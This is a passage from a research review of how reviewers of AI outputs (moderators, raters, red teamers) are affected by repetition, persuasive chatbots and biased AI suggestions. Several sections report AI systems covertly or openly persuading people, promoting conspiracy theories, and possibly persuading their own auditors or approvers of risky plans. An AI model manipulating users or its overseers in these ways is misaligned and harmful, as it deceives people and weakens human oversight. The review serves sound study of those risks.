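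Participants looked at pictures of a jar of pennies worth about $10 and approved or rejected someone's estimate of its value. For one group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the other, they stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they accepted but risked a $5 fine if a random check found it badly wrong. Gino and Bazerman then compared how often each group approved the same $14 estimates:

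| Study | Participants | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for approving | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| Pay for approving, then own estimates | 74 | 43% | 12% |
| Pay for approving (half of the participants) | 148 in all | 56% | 32% |
| Fixed pay (the other half) | 148 in all | 31% | 16% |
| Pay for correct decisions | 65 | 19% | 3% |

In the second study, participants then estimated the jar's contents themselves. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group, which suggests they had partly come to believe the inflated figures.

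Bazerman no longer stands by any of these findings. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record the source of the data in their joint papers, he writes that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it did not confirm the original result. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

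These figures should therefore carry almost no weight, which leaves the idea that reviewers overlook a slow decline without good experimental support. Two other results give some reason to doubt it. Levari and colleagues found no significant difference between a gradual and a sudden fall in the share of blue dots, though they changed how common the targets were rather than how bad they were. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found in four experiments that people were more likely to engage in severe corruption when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had first engaged in minor corruption, though watching someone else's conduct get worse may well be different. The question matters enough for AI review that someone should repeat the jar experiment with chatbot answers.

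### Wrongdoing read about many times

There is better evidence that repetition makes a particular wrong seem less serious. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 participants judged a misdeed less severely after reading the same description of it several times. Those experiments were short, but Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) followed them up with a study paced more like a job, *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*.

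Researchers texted people in the United States five news headlines a day for 15 days and asked how interesting each one was. Eight of the headlines were false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On the 16th day, 607 people rated these eight headlines and eight new ones. Counting this final survey, they had seen each of the repeated headlines between 2 and 16 times.

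People rated how unethical the wrongdoings were on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the repeated ones an average of 79.40 and the new ones 80.85. This difference is about 0.12 standard deviations, half of what Effron had found in the laboratory with similar headlines. People also felt less angry about the repeated wrongdoings, which statistically accounted for most of the difference, as desensitisation would predict. The repeated acts also seemed less unusual, which accounted for a smaller part.

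Each further view lowered the rating, but by less than the one before. The rating fell by 0.8 points for each unit on a logarithmic scale of views, or about 2.2 points between one view and 16. If that curve continued, a thousand views would lower the rating by about 5.5 points. Most people would still find the act very wrong, so the effect could change decisions on borderline posts but would rarely change them on clear ones.

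Participants also rated the repeated headlines as truer than the new ones, at 51.12 against 47.33. They still condemned the repeated wrongs less, even though people might be expected to condemn a wrong more strongly once they think it really happened. A moderator who repeatedly sees the same invented scandal may therefore find it a little more believable and a little less shocking.

Pillai and colleagues compared ratings of repeated and new headlines that the same people gave in one sitting. If two weeks of reading about corporate scandals had made these people more tolerant of wrongdoing in general, their ratings of both kinds would have fallen, and the comparison would not have shown it. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to carry over to new descriptions of the same wrong, but they did not test this. The gap matters for AI review because a red teamer sees variations on a theme more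 often than the same text 16 times.

### Exposure to hate speech

Research on hate speech comes closer to showing a general change in attitude, although most of it is correlational. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two nationally representative surveys in Poland and one experiment.

In the first survey, of 1,007 adults, those who often came across hate speech tended to find it less offensive, and those who found it less offensive tended to be more prejudiced against the groups it targeted. The second survey, of 682 people aged 16 to 18, found a similar pattern for refugees.

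Neither survey can show that exposure came first. Prejudiced people may choose websites where hateful comments are common, and may never have found such comments very offensive. *Media of Contempt* (Soral, Liu and Bilewicz, 2020) has the same problem. It asked 1,060 Polish adults about their main sources of information and questioned 628 of them again six months later. Frequent social media users saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal than people who relied on traditional media did, but the participants had chosen their own media.

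International Business Times' *Exposure to hate speech could make you more prejudiced, study finds* describes an experiment in which Polish undergraduates read five pages from discussion forums and judged the pages' design and readability. Students who saw hateful comments on those pages were afterwards less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced against its targets than students who did not.

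This result is fragile because the study had only 76 participants. An experiment with 38 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.65 standard deviations or larger, far above the 0.12 that Pillai and colleagues measured. When a study this small does detect a smaller effect, its estimate is usually too large. A direct replication with several hundred people would be more informative than another survey.

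The students were also asked to judge the layout, which gave them a reason to look past what the comments said. Their task may resemble that of a rater who compares the clarity of two answers that both contain something nasty. It is much less like that of a moderator who must decide whether each comment is hateful. Asking people to judge truth first weakened the effect of repetition on belief. Asking them to judge offensiveness might protect them similarly, but this experiment did not test that.

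Researchers from the same group reported in a later brain-imaging study that exposure to hate speech weakened the brain processes people use to understand others' pain, according to PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study reveals hate speech dulls brain's empathy responses* (2023). The participants had similar political attitudes and education, so the result might not hold more widely. We also can't tell from a weaker brain response whether someone would flag fewer comments.

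*Hate Speech Epidemic* goes further and argues that desensitisation makes people less able to recognise offensive content. That would be a loss of sensitivity, whereas a person who finds every hateful comment a little less offensive has only shifted their standard. The two problems would need different remedies, since a reviewer who can still correctly rank comments by offensiveness may only need a reminder of the standard.

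### When standards loosen and when they tighten

Desensitisation would make reviewers laxer as exposure builds up, while the effect found in the Harvard studies would make them stricter when bad items become rare. These predictions conflict most sharply for someone who has seen a great deal of bad material and now sees less of it, such as a rater who has worked on several versions of an improving model.

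If the share of bad items rises instead, both explanations predict laxer review. If it stays the same, relative judgement predicts no change, so a stable queue is the best test of desensitisation. Levari and colleagues' study of research proposals included a group of students who reviewed a stable queue. A third of the proposals they read were unethical, and some were disgusting, but the students were as likely to reject borderline proposals at the end as at the beginning. Desensitisation apparently did not change their decisions within a session, though it might over months.

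When the share falls, how reviewers' standards shift depends largely on feedback. Reviewers seldom learn whether each decision was right, because they are needed only when the answers aren't already known. They may get some feedback late, through audits, appeals or seeded test items, but Lyu and colleagues point out that the effects of delayed or partial feedback are unknown. Appeals could make moderators more lenient, because users have more reason to contest a wrongful removal than to report that a manipulative post stayed up. Moderators would then hear mainly about false alarms, like the people in the experiments who got feedback.

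The severity of the remaining bad items matters too. Albrecht and Spektor describe later work by Levari in which the tendency to flag milder items shrank or disappeared when the rare items also became more extreme. An automated filter that removes the worst material before review should therefore make reviewers stricter about what is left. If the filter passes only the worst cases to people, moderate ones may start to look harmless.

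None of this applies to someone who has stopped reading, as many testers in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents probably had. Lyu and colleagues found that people generally answered faster once targets were rare, which may explain why they missed some of the obvious targets.

Albrecht and Spektor note that a shift caused by comparison could be either a lasting change in the category or a passing effect of recent items. The moral repetition effect was still measurable in the survey after the last day of texts. If comparison effects fade overnight while desensitisation persists, a moderator might be strict on a quiet afternoon but still become more lenient over the year.

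## Experiments on persuasion by conversation and over several weeks

In the experiments on repetition, people mostly read single sentences without supporting reasons. Reviewers also read arguments, sometimes for hours, and those who test chatbots get a reply when they object. Some researchers have come closer to these conditions by paying people to follow the other side's media for a month, and others by having people talk with an AI that tries to change their minds.

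### A month of the other side's media

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. They picked about 40% at random, offered them $15 an hour to watch the rival channel CNN instead, and gave them weekly quizzes to check that they did. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks.

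Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that they were 7 points more likely than the other viewers to support voting by mail, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They also became more critical of Donald Trump and more aware of bias at Fox. Their attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed. Two months later most had gone back to Fox, and their old opinions had largely returned, though Kalla calls the later data inconclusive.

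The viewers did not come to like CNN more or trust Biden more. They had adopted some beliefs without any sign of identifying with the source. A moderator could likewise pick up claims from people they still despise, and an employer who watched only for changed loyalties would not notice the change in beliefs.

Broockman and Kalla think the viewers learned things that Fox had left out. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, gives the same interpretation and reports no backlash. To that extent the change was an improvement. But a one-sided selection of facts can also mislead, and a reviewer whose queue covers one subject from one side sees that kind of selection.

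The month's viewing came to about 23 hours of CNN, or three eight-hour shifts, so a full-time moderator could exceed that amount of exposure in the first week. But moderators still follow their usual news after work. The paid viewers' old opinions returned along with their old viewing habits, so a moderator's usual sources might offset part of the queue's effect.

A similar experiment on Twitter had the opposite result. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, offered Democrats and Republicans $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats became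 slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

Bail and colleagues also estimate a shift of 0.59 standard deviations among the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the tweets correctly. This estimate assumes that only these attentive followers changed, so it attributes the same overall shift to fewer people. It therefore does not show that closer reading caused a bigger backlash.

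Counterarguing may explain the backlash. People who read something they disagree with often answer it in their heads, and may give themselves new reasons to keep their view. A moderator who reacted like this would become harsher towards a claim over time and might start removing accurate posts that resemble it. But Bail and colleagues could not identify the cause, and they could not rule out that reading more about politics of any kind would have had the same effect.

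It is unclear which result is the better guide to moderation. Tweets from the other party's politicians are easy to dismiss, but hours of reporting contain facts that viewers may be unable to rebut. If that explains the difference, a queue full of slogans would strengthen moderators' existing views, and a queue full of long, apparently well-sourced videos would be more likely to change them. Participants in the Twitter experiment also saw few tweets by a moderator's standards. A moderator who reviews 3,000 items a shift would get through a month of those tweets in about two hours.

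### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The longest AI experiment had a much weaker effect than one might expect from its length. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they gave 1,422 of these people a version secretly instructed to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end 632 of them had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

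Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The participants encountered very little manipulation, so this is only weak evidence that people can spend two months with a manipulative AI and come to little harm. Some 40% of the treated group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics midway through to give it more chances to come up. On average, people had 3.0 conversations that mentioned it if their chatbot was in favour and 1.8 if it was against. The sentences that named basic income typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The average person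 therefore read about 100 to 160 words about it in eight weeks, less than the open group read in a few minutes.

The experiment therefore shows that covert persuasion is hard to deliver in ordinary use. It does not show that heavy exposure is harmless.

But a low dose cannot be the whole explanation. Even among people who did have a persuasive conversation, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings had more persuasive conversations, an average of 1.87 in the top third against 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. However, we can't infer much about the effect of a hundred conversations from the difference between one and two.

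The effect may have faded within days. The estimate was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before it. These groups depended on what people chose to talk about, so other differences between them could explain the gap. The weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small.

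Their side experiment is closer to the situation of a rater paid to read answers on an assigned subject, and its result is less reassuring. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to take a favourable view with some participants, chosen at random, and it gave the rest a balanced one. The slanted version made attitudes more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. When participants had to discuss the topic, a hidden slant had about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign.

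### Why the AI beats expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked at what makes open conversations with an AI so effective. In three of their four experiments, people in Britain rated a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader and rated it again. A conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. These are the average shifts in opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political:

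| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could supply and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it argued.

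The accuracy of the claims made little difference to how much opinions shifted, and the total number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. People also barely noticed falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Reviewers should do better than this, since catching falsehoods is their job and they can look things up. But 37 claims in 14 minutes leaves about 23 seconds for each, including the time to write a reply. Many of the US data workers in the union survey said they had too little time to do their tasks accurately. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with the wrong objectives could persuade its auditors.

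They surveyed participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The Fox viewers similarly returned to their old opinions. Reviewers, however, go back to the same kind of material every day, so the effect on them may never fade much.

It is still unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) gives some reason to think they may not do so quickly. It followed people over a series of exchanges with AI and found that their convictions tended to stay near where they began. People who trusted language models more changed their views more, as did those who were more agreeable, more extraverted and fonder of thinking hard. Employers might look for that last trait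 in a reviewer.

### Arguments for false conclusions

People can reasonably disagree about most of the policies in these experiments, whereas many reviewers have to catch outright falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI that argued either for or against it. The first of four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a model with its safeguards removed. The AI raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it promoted the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory. The two effects did not differ significantly, so the experiment showed no average advantage for the truth.

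Large shifts in belief were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. About 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it, which lowered belief by 14 points.

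In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate claims. When it promoted a conspiracy theory under this rule, belief rose by 4.6 points, roughly a third of the earlier effect. Some of the effect remained because an AI can support a false conclusion with true facts by leaving out their context. Reviewers who check each claim separately would find nothing to flag in such an answer, and might end up believing its conclusion.

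Afterwards, people who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, and it agrees with the finding that repetition loses its effect when people learn which claims were false. But the correction came right after a single conversation and addressed what that person had just read. A reviewer who has absorbed a claim over several months rarely gets such a prompt and specific correction.

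The participants were undecided at the start, so a moderator who already thinks a theory absurd would probably be persuaded less. Frequent users of AI were also harder to persuade, but people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Hearing the case for a conspiracy theory slightly raised people's trust in AI. If that increase lasts, one misleading conversation could make the next more effective, although Costello and colleagues did not test this.

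Even when people came to believe a theory more, they became only a little more willing to post in favour of it. The increase was about 9 percentage points with each of Claude and Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what others will see. An employer can see a reviewer's decisions, so a reviewer's beliefs might change before their decisions do. In Effron and Raj's fake news experiments, however, people became more willing to share fake news without believing it more, so it would be useful for an employer to measure both beliefs and decisions.

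### Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you

Reviewers have one advantage over most people in these experiments because they expect trouble. According to persuasion knowledge theory, people resist an attempt to influence them once they recognise it. Recent experiments with chatbots mostly support this.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 participants a short warning before a political conversation with an AI. It explained that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

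*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a similar result with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a label identifying it as an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its purpose, the shift was 6.3 points. The label probably didn't reduce the shift because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

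Raters know this too, but they often do not know whether the answer on the screen is pushing them towards something. A red teamer who has asked the model for propaganda does know, and is therefore more like the people who saw the instructions. Those people still moved by 6.3 points in one short conversation.

In a third experiment, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories, and warning people that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Neither did telling the AI to be concise, which halved the length of its replies. Its effect dropped sharply only when it had to argue without facts or reasoned rebuttals. Perhaps people who expect persuasion discount weak or one-sided arguments but still accept good evidence. However, reviewers also have to worry about false claims with plenty of apparent evidence, and none of the three experiments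 tested a warning against those.

Warnings seem to work more reliably against arguments than against repetition. This is plausible because people notice an argument more easily than a feeling of familiarity, and someone who expects an argument can look for its flaw. But these experiments measured a warning's effect only within one session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosure, and a reviewer who heard the warning during training has had plenty of time to get used to it.

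Inoculation goes further than a warning by showing people a weakened version of a misleading argument together with its rebuttal, so that they have an answer ready when they meet the full version. Orchinik and Rand's participants saw neither a sample argument nor a rebuttal, so their result doesn't show how much inoculation would add. Training reviewers with real examples of manipulative answers and explaining the trick in each would be fairly close to inoculation. It would be worth testing whether such training still protects them after a few months in the job.

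### Arguing back, and writing the argument yourself

Warnings may work partly by getting people to argue back. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported more counterarguing when they knew the chatbot's purpose. But they reported this after giving their final opinion, so the experiment cannot show that counterarguing was what protected them.

If arguing back does protect people from persuasion, they have less of that protection in conversations with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People argued less with the supposed AI and changed their minds more. Many thought of an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to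 change it.

Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, and the topics were trivial. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite research in which dialogue was about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was a human or an AI. The effect may therefore be limited to low-stakes conversations. A reviewer has a professional reason to object, but raters who only have to choose between two answers have nobody to object to, and can mark an answer as worse without working out what is wrong with it.

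MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's advice by challenging it. The harder they pushed, the more strongly the model's replies defended its original answer. Because the number of claims strongly predicts persuasion, a tester who argues with a model at length may prompt it to produce more of the claims that persuade people. Looking a claim up elsewhere avoids this problem.

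Red teamers face another risk because they write persuasive material themselves. People who argue for a position come to accept it more because they think up reasons that make sense to them, an effect called self-persuasion. A tester who spends a week writing as a white supremacist might be vulnerable to this even if the model's replies were useless.

The closest evidence is *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment on political argument. Some people defended their own opinion while an AI argued against it, and others argued against their own opinion while the AI defended it. The people who defended their own opinion softened it more than the other group did, and more than people who wrote an essay without an AI. Reading the AI's case for the other side apparently softened opinions more than writing that case oneself. One suggested explanation is that people who read an articulate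 AI's defense of their real opinion saw little reason to reconsider it.

This is mildly reassuring for a red teamer whose model refuses and explains why racism is wrong, because the model's reply then supports the tester's view. When the model complies, the tester has written half of a case they reject and then reads the other half, and no one in this experiment was in that position. The comparison with the essay writers was also statistically weak, so for now we know very little about self-persuasion in red teamers.

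### Which reviewers get a strong dose

None of these experiments involved working reviewers, so applying them to particular jobs requires inference. Red teamers who test whether a model can persuade or deceive most resemble the open-conversation group, because they hold long exchanges on a single subject and receive unlimited text at full speed. They know the model may try to persuade or deceive them, which might halve the effect of each conversation, but they may have hundreds of these conversations.

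Raters with a varied queue look more like the covert group. If a model leans slightly towards one view of basic income, a rater who sees answers about recipes, tax and football will rarely meet that view, and then only in a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues' treated participants had about 65 conversations each, and the topic came up in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two. But at the same rate, a rater who read 100 answers a day, five days a week, for eight weeks would meet the topic about 136 times. A rater on a project about a single subject would meet that subject all day, as in the side experiment on social media.

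Moderators mostly take in content without answering it, so the CNN and Twitter experiments fit them best. People who approve an AI agent's commands don't fit any of the groups very well, because they read little, and what they read concerns their own work. But an agent seeking approval for a risky plan could argue for it openly, to someone with little time and several reasons to say yes. The results on quantity of information suggest that a long, detailed justification might be more persuasive than a short one, even if much of it were wrong.

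All of these comparisons assume that people have no ongoing relationship with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that research has been moving from large-scale misleading content towards subtler influence, such as flattery and emotional exploitation. It calls for more work on how people's relationships with AI will change as they interact with it more closely and as developers train systems to adapt to people's psychology. In Velez and colleagues' study, participants' average trust in their chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first four weeks. Those who trusted it seemed easier to persuade later, but the difference was not statistically significant. A tester who works with the same model every day for a year might come to trust it far more, or might learn its persuasive tactics so well that they no longer work.

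## Experiments and usage records on people who check AI outputs

An AI system can influence people by repeatedly giving the same kind of answer, even without making an argument. Many reviewers see such answers as they work. For example, a moderator may see a classifier's label on a post, and an annotator may correct values that a model has already filled in.

People who check AI outputs can make two well-known errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Either might end as soon as the AI's answers are no longer shown. For someone who reviews for months, it matters more whether they start making the AI's mistakes on their own, and a few experiments have tested this by switching the AI off.

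### Correcting an AI's suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each of ten screens showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong. The first three were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the others. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

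The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. This is evidence against a lasting first impression, but the test was short. More than half of the later suggestions were wrong, so people who started with three good ones soon saw bad ones. A good impression would last much longer with a system that errs once in a hundred answers. The annotators could also compare each figure with the table on the same screen, so they had little need to rely on their impression of the AI. Beck and colleagues cite other research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

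Some annotators had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other annotators, so they let more wrong figures through but also threw out fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66%). In signal detection terms, the extra typing raised their threshold for rejecting a suggestion. A moderation tool that requires a written reason for every removal might have the same effect from the first day. An employer who introduced such a form halfway through a study of exposure could easily mistake its effect for a gradual change in the reviewers.

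About 1,200 of the annotators had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who viewed it favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also changed more figures that were right. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics could explain their results. Still, if working with an AI makes people trust it more, exposure might lead them to accept more of its mistakes. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of annotators made no difference, as with the $1 bonus in the research on repetition.

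People caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. An AI that makes mostly this last kind of error would look very reliable to the people checking it.

### Errors that continue after the AI is gone

The most direct test of lasting change comes from three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants judged whether images of tissue, made up of dark and light cells, showed a fictitious disease. Half learned that a majority of dark cells meant "positive", and half that a majority of light cells did. The rule was easy to apply, and people working alone made few mistakes.

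An AI, also fictitious, placed a label above each image. It was right about 50 of the 60 samples. The ten it got wrong were all of one type, with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the labels misjudged 2.2 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations.

The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples after the AI had been switched off. While the AI was on, the assisted group misjudged 35% of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with 6% for the unassisted group. Afterwards the rates were 18% and 5%. The assisted group's error rate fell by about half once the AI's labels were gone, but it was still more than three times the unassisted group's.

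Fatigue does not seem to explain these later errors. A tired person would also have got more of the mirror-image samples wrong, since those samples, with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones, should be about as hard to judge. The formerly assisted group misjudged only 2% of them. The results fit a shift in the threshold for sorting samples. Someone who had learned that mostly dark means positive would now call a sample positive at just under 40% dark cells instead of 50%. The results for perfectly balanced samples, which the AI had never labelled, also fit this shift. Of five such samples, the assisted group sorted an average of 2.9 in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 for the unassisted group.

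Individual results also varied widely. The 18% average had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, which suggests that a minority adopted the AI's rule almost completely while most people dropped it. If real reviewers vary as much, a team's average change could look harmless even though a few members had become unreliable.

In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI. Those who had the AI first misjudged 37% of the critical samples with it and 33% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who worked alone first misjudged 7%, then 37% with the AI, so having done the task well unaided did not protect them. About four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

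Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors people kept making without the AI's help, and both probably contribute. People may need time to start looking closely again after relying on labels, or they may have learned the AI's rule. In the third experiment, errors did not decline significantly over 40 unassisted samples, which favours the second explanation. In the second experiment, the immediate drop in errors once the AI's help ended suggests that many people had been following the label.

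The second phase came immediately after the first, although Vicente and Matute write of an influence "in the long term". Similar sessions in their later research took about 14 minutes, and nobody tested whether the bias would last until the next day. The participants were also beginners who had learned about the disease only a few minutes earlier, and a professional with years of correct practice might be harder to influence. The one example from real work is a case study they cite elsewhere, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The researchers who reported it believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

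### Bias that builds up over a session

A common remedy for anchoring is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. Participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) did this and still became more biased.

In the main task, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. Participants then saw the answer of an AI that called about 65% of the groups more sad, and could change their own. Over 300 rounds, the share of "more sad" first answers, the measure of learning, rose among 50 participants from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. It averaged 56.3% across all blocks, 0.84 standard deviations above their earlier level without the AI.

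Glickman and Sharot also varied where the answers came from and what participants believed about them, with 50 people in each group:

| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" first answers, first to last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
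| People | Another person | No significant rise | 11% |

Labeling answers as coming from an AI roughly doubled or tripled people's willingness to defer to them, whether a human or an AI had produced them. The AI's answers were also more strongly slanted than the human ones, which added to the effect. A reviewer who works with a consistently slanted system and believes it is competent is exposed to both influences.

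The AI learned its bias from people. Fifty earlier participants had called 53% of the groups sad, and a neural network trained on their answers called 65% sad. The network amplified the bias because the training answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a bias of three percentage points, the bias stayed at three points, but when they used random answers with the same bias, the network called every group sad. Inconsistent raters who share a small bias could therefore train a model with a large one, and later raters could learn the larger bias from the model.

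A second task produced a smaller effect. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going left to right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points. After 30 rounds with it, 120 people overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 beforehand. Another 50 people worked only with this algorithm for five blocks. Their bias grew from block to block until they overestimated by 5.0 points on average, having taken on about a fifth of the algorithm's error.

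When the algorithm was accurate, the same learning reduced people's average error on the dots from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Learning from a partner who seems better at a task is sensible and usually helps in daily life, but it is a problem in review because the reviewer's job is to catch the partner's mistakes.

Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them about equally. Asking reviewers whether the AI has changed their judgement is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

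The last experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that produced a White man 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. Participants looked at sets of three such pictures for 1.5 seconds per set. Before and afterwards, they chose which of six photographed real people was most likely to be a financial manager. The share who picked the White man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. It did not rise among people who looked at abstract patterns instead. This experiment is closer to a moderator's work because participants only watched, and they made their choices when they were no longer looking at AI images. But the question has no correct answer, and some participants may have taken the pictures as information about the profession.

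Glickman and Sharot leave open whether any of these effects last. Unlike Vicente and Matute, they did not take the AI away in the face and dot tasks. Together, the two sets of experiments show that a bias can build up over a few hundred judgements and can persist for a few minutes after the AI is removed. Effects over months, the timescale that matters for reviewers, remain untested.

### Whether a warning prevents it

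Three further experiments with the tissue task asked whether a warning stops people from taking on the AI's bias. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, told some participants in the first experiment that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. In the other two they used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. These are the average error rates on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong:

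| Experiment and group | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| First (175 students): no information | 29% | 19% |
| First: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second (198 people): no warning | About 30% | About 28% |
| Second: general warning | About 17% | About 14% |
| Third (243 people): no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
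| Third: warned, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups did better every time, but the evidence that warnings help is weaker than it looks in the table. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly after the AI was gone. In the third, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who never had the AI, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute conclude from this that the warning reduced the inherited bias, but the direct comparison between warned and unwarned people was not significant. The second experiment gives the best support because the warning had a clear effect over the whole session.

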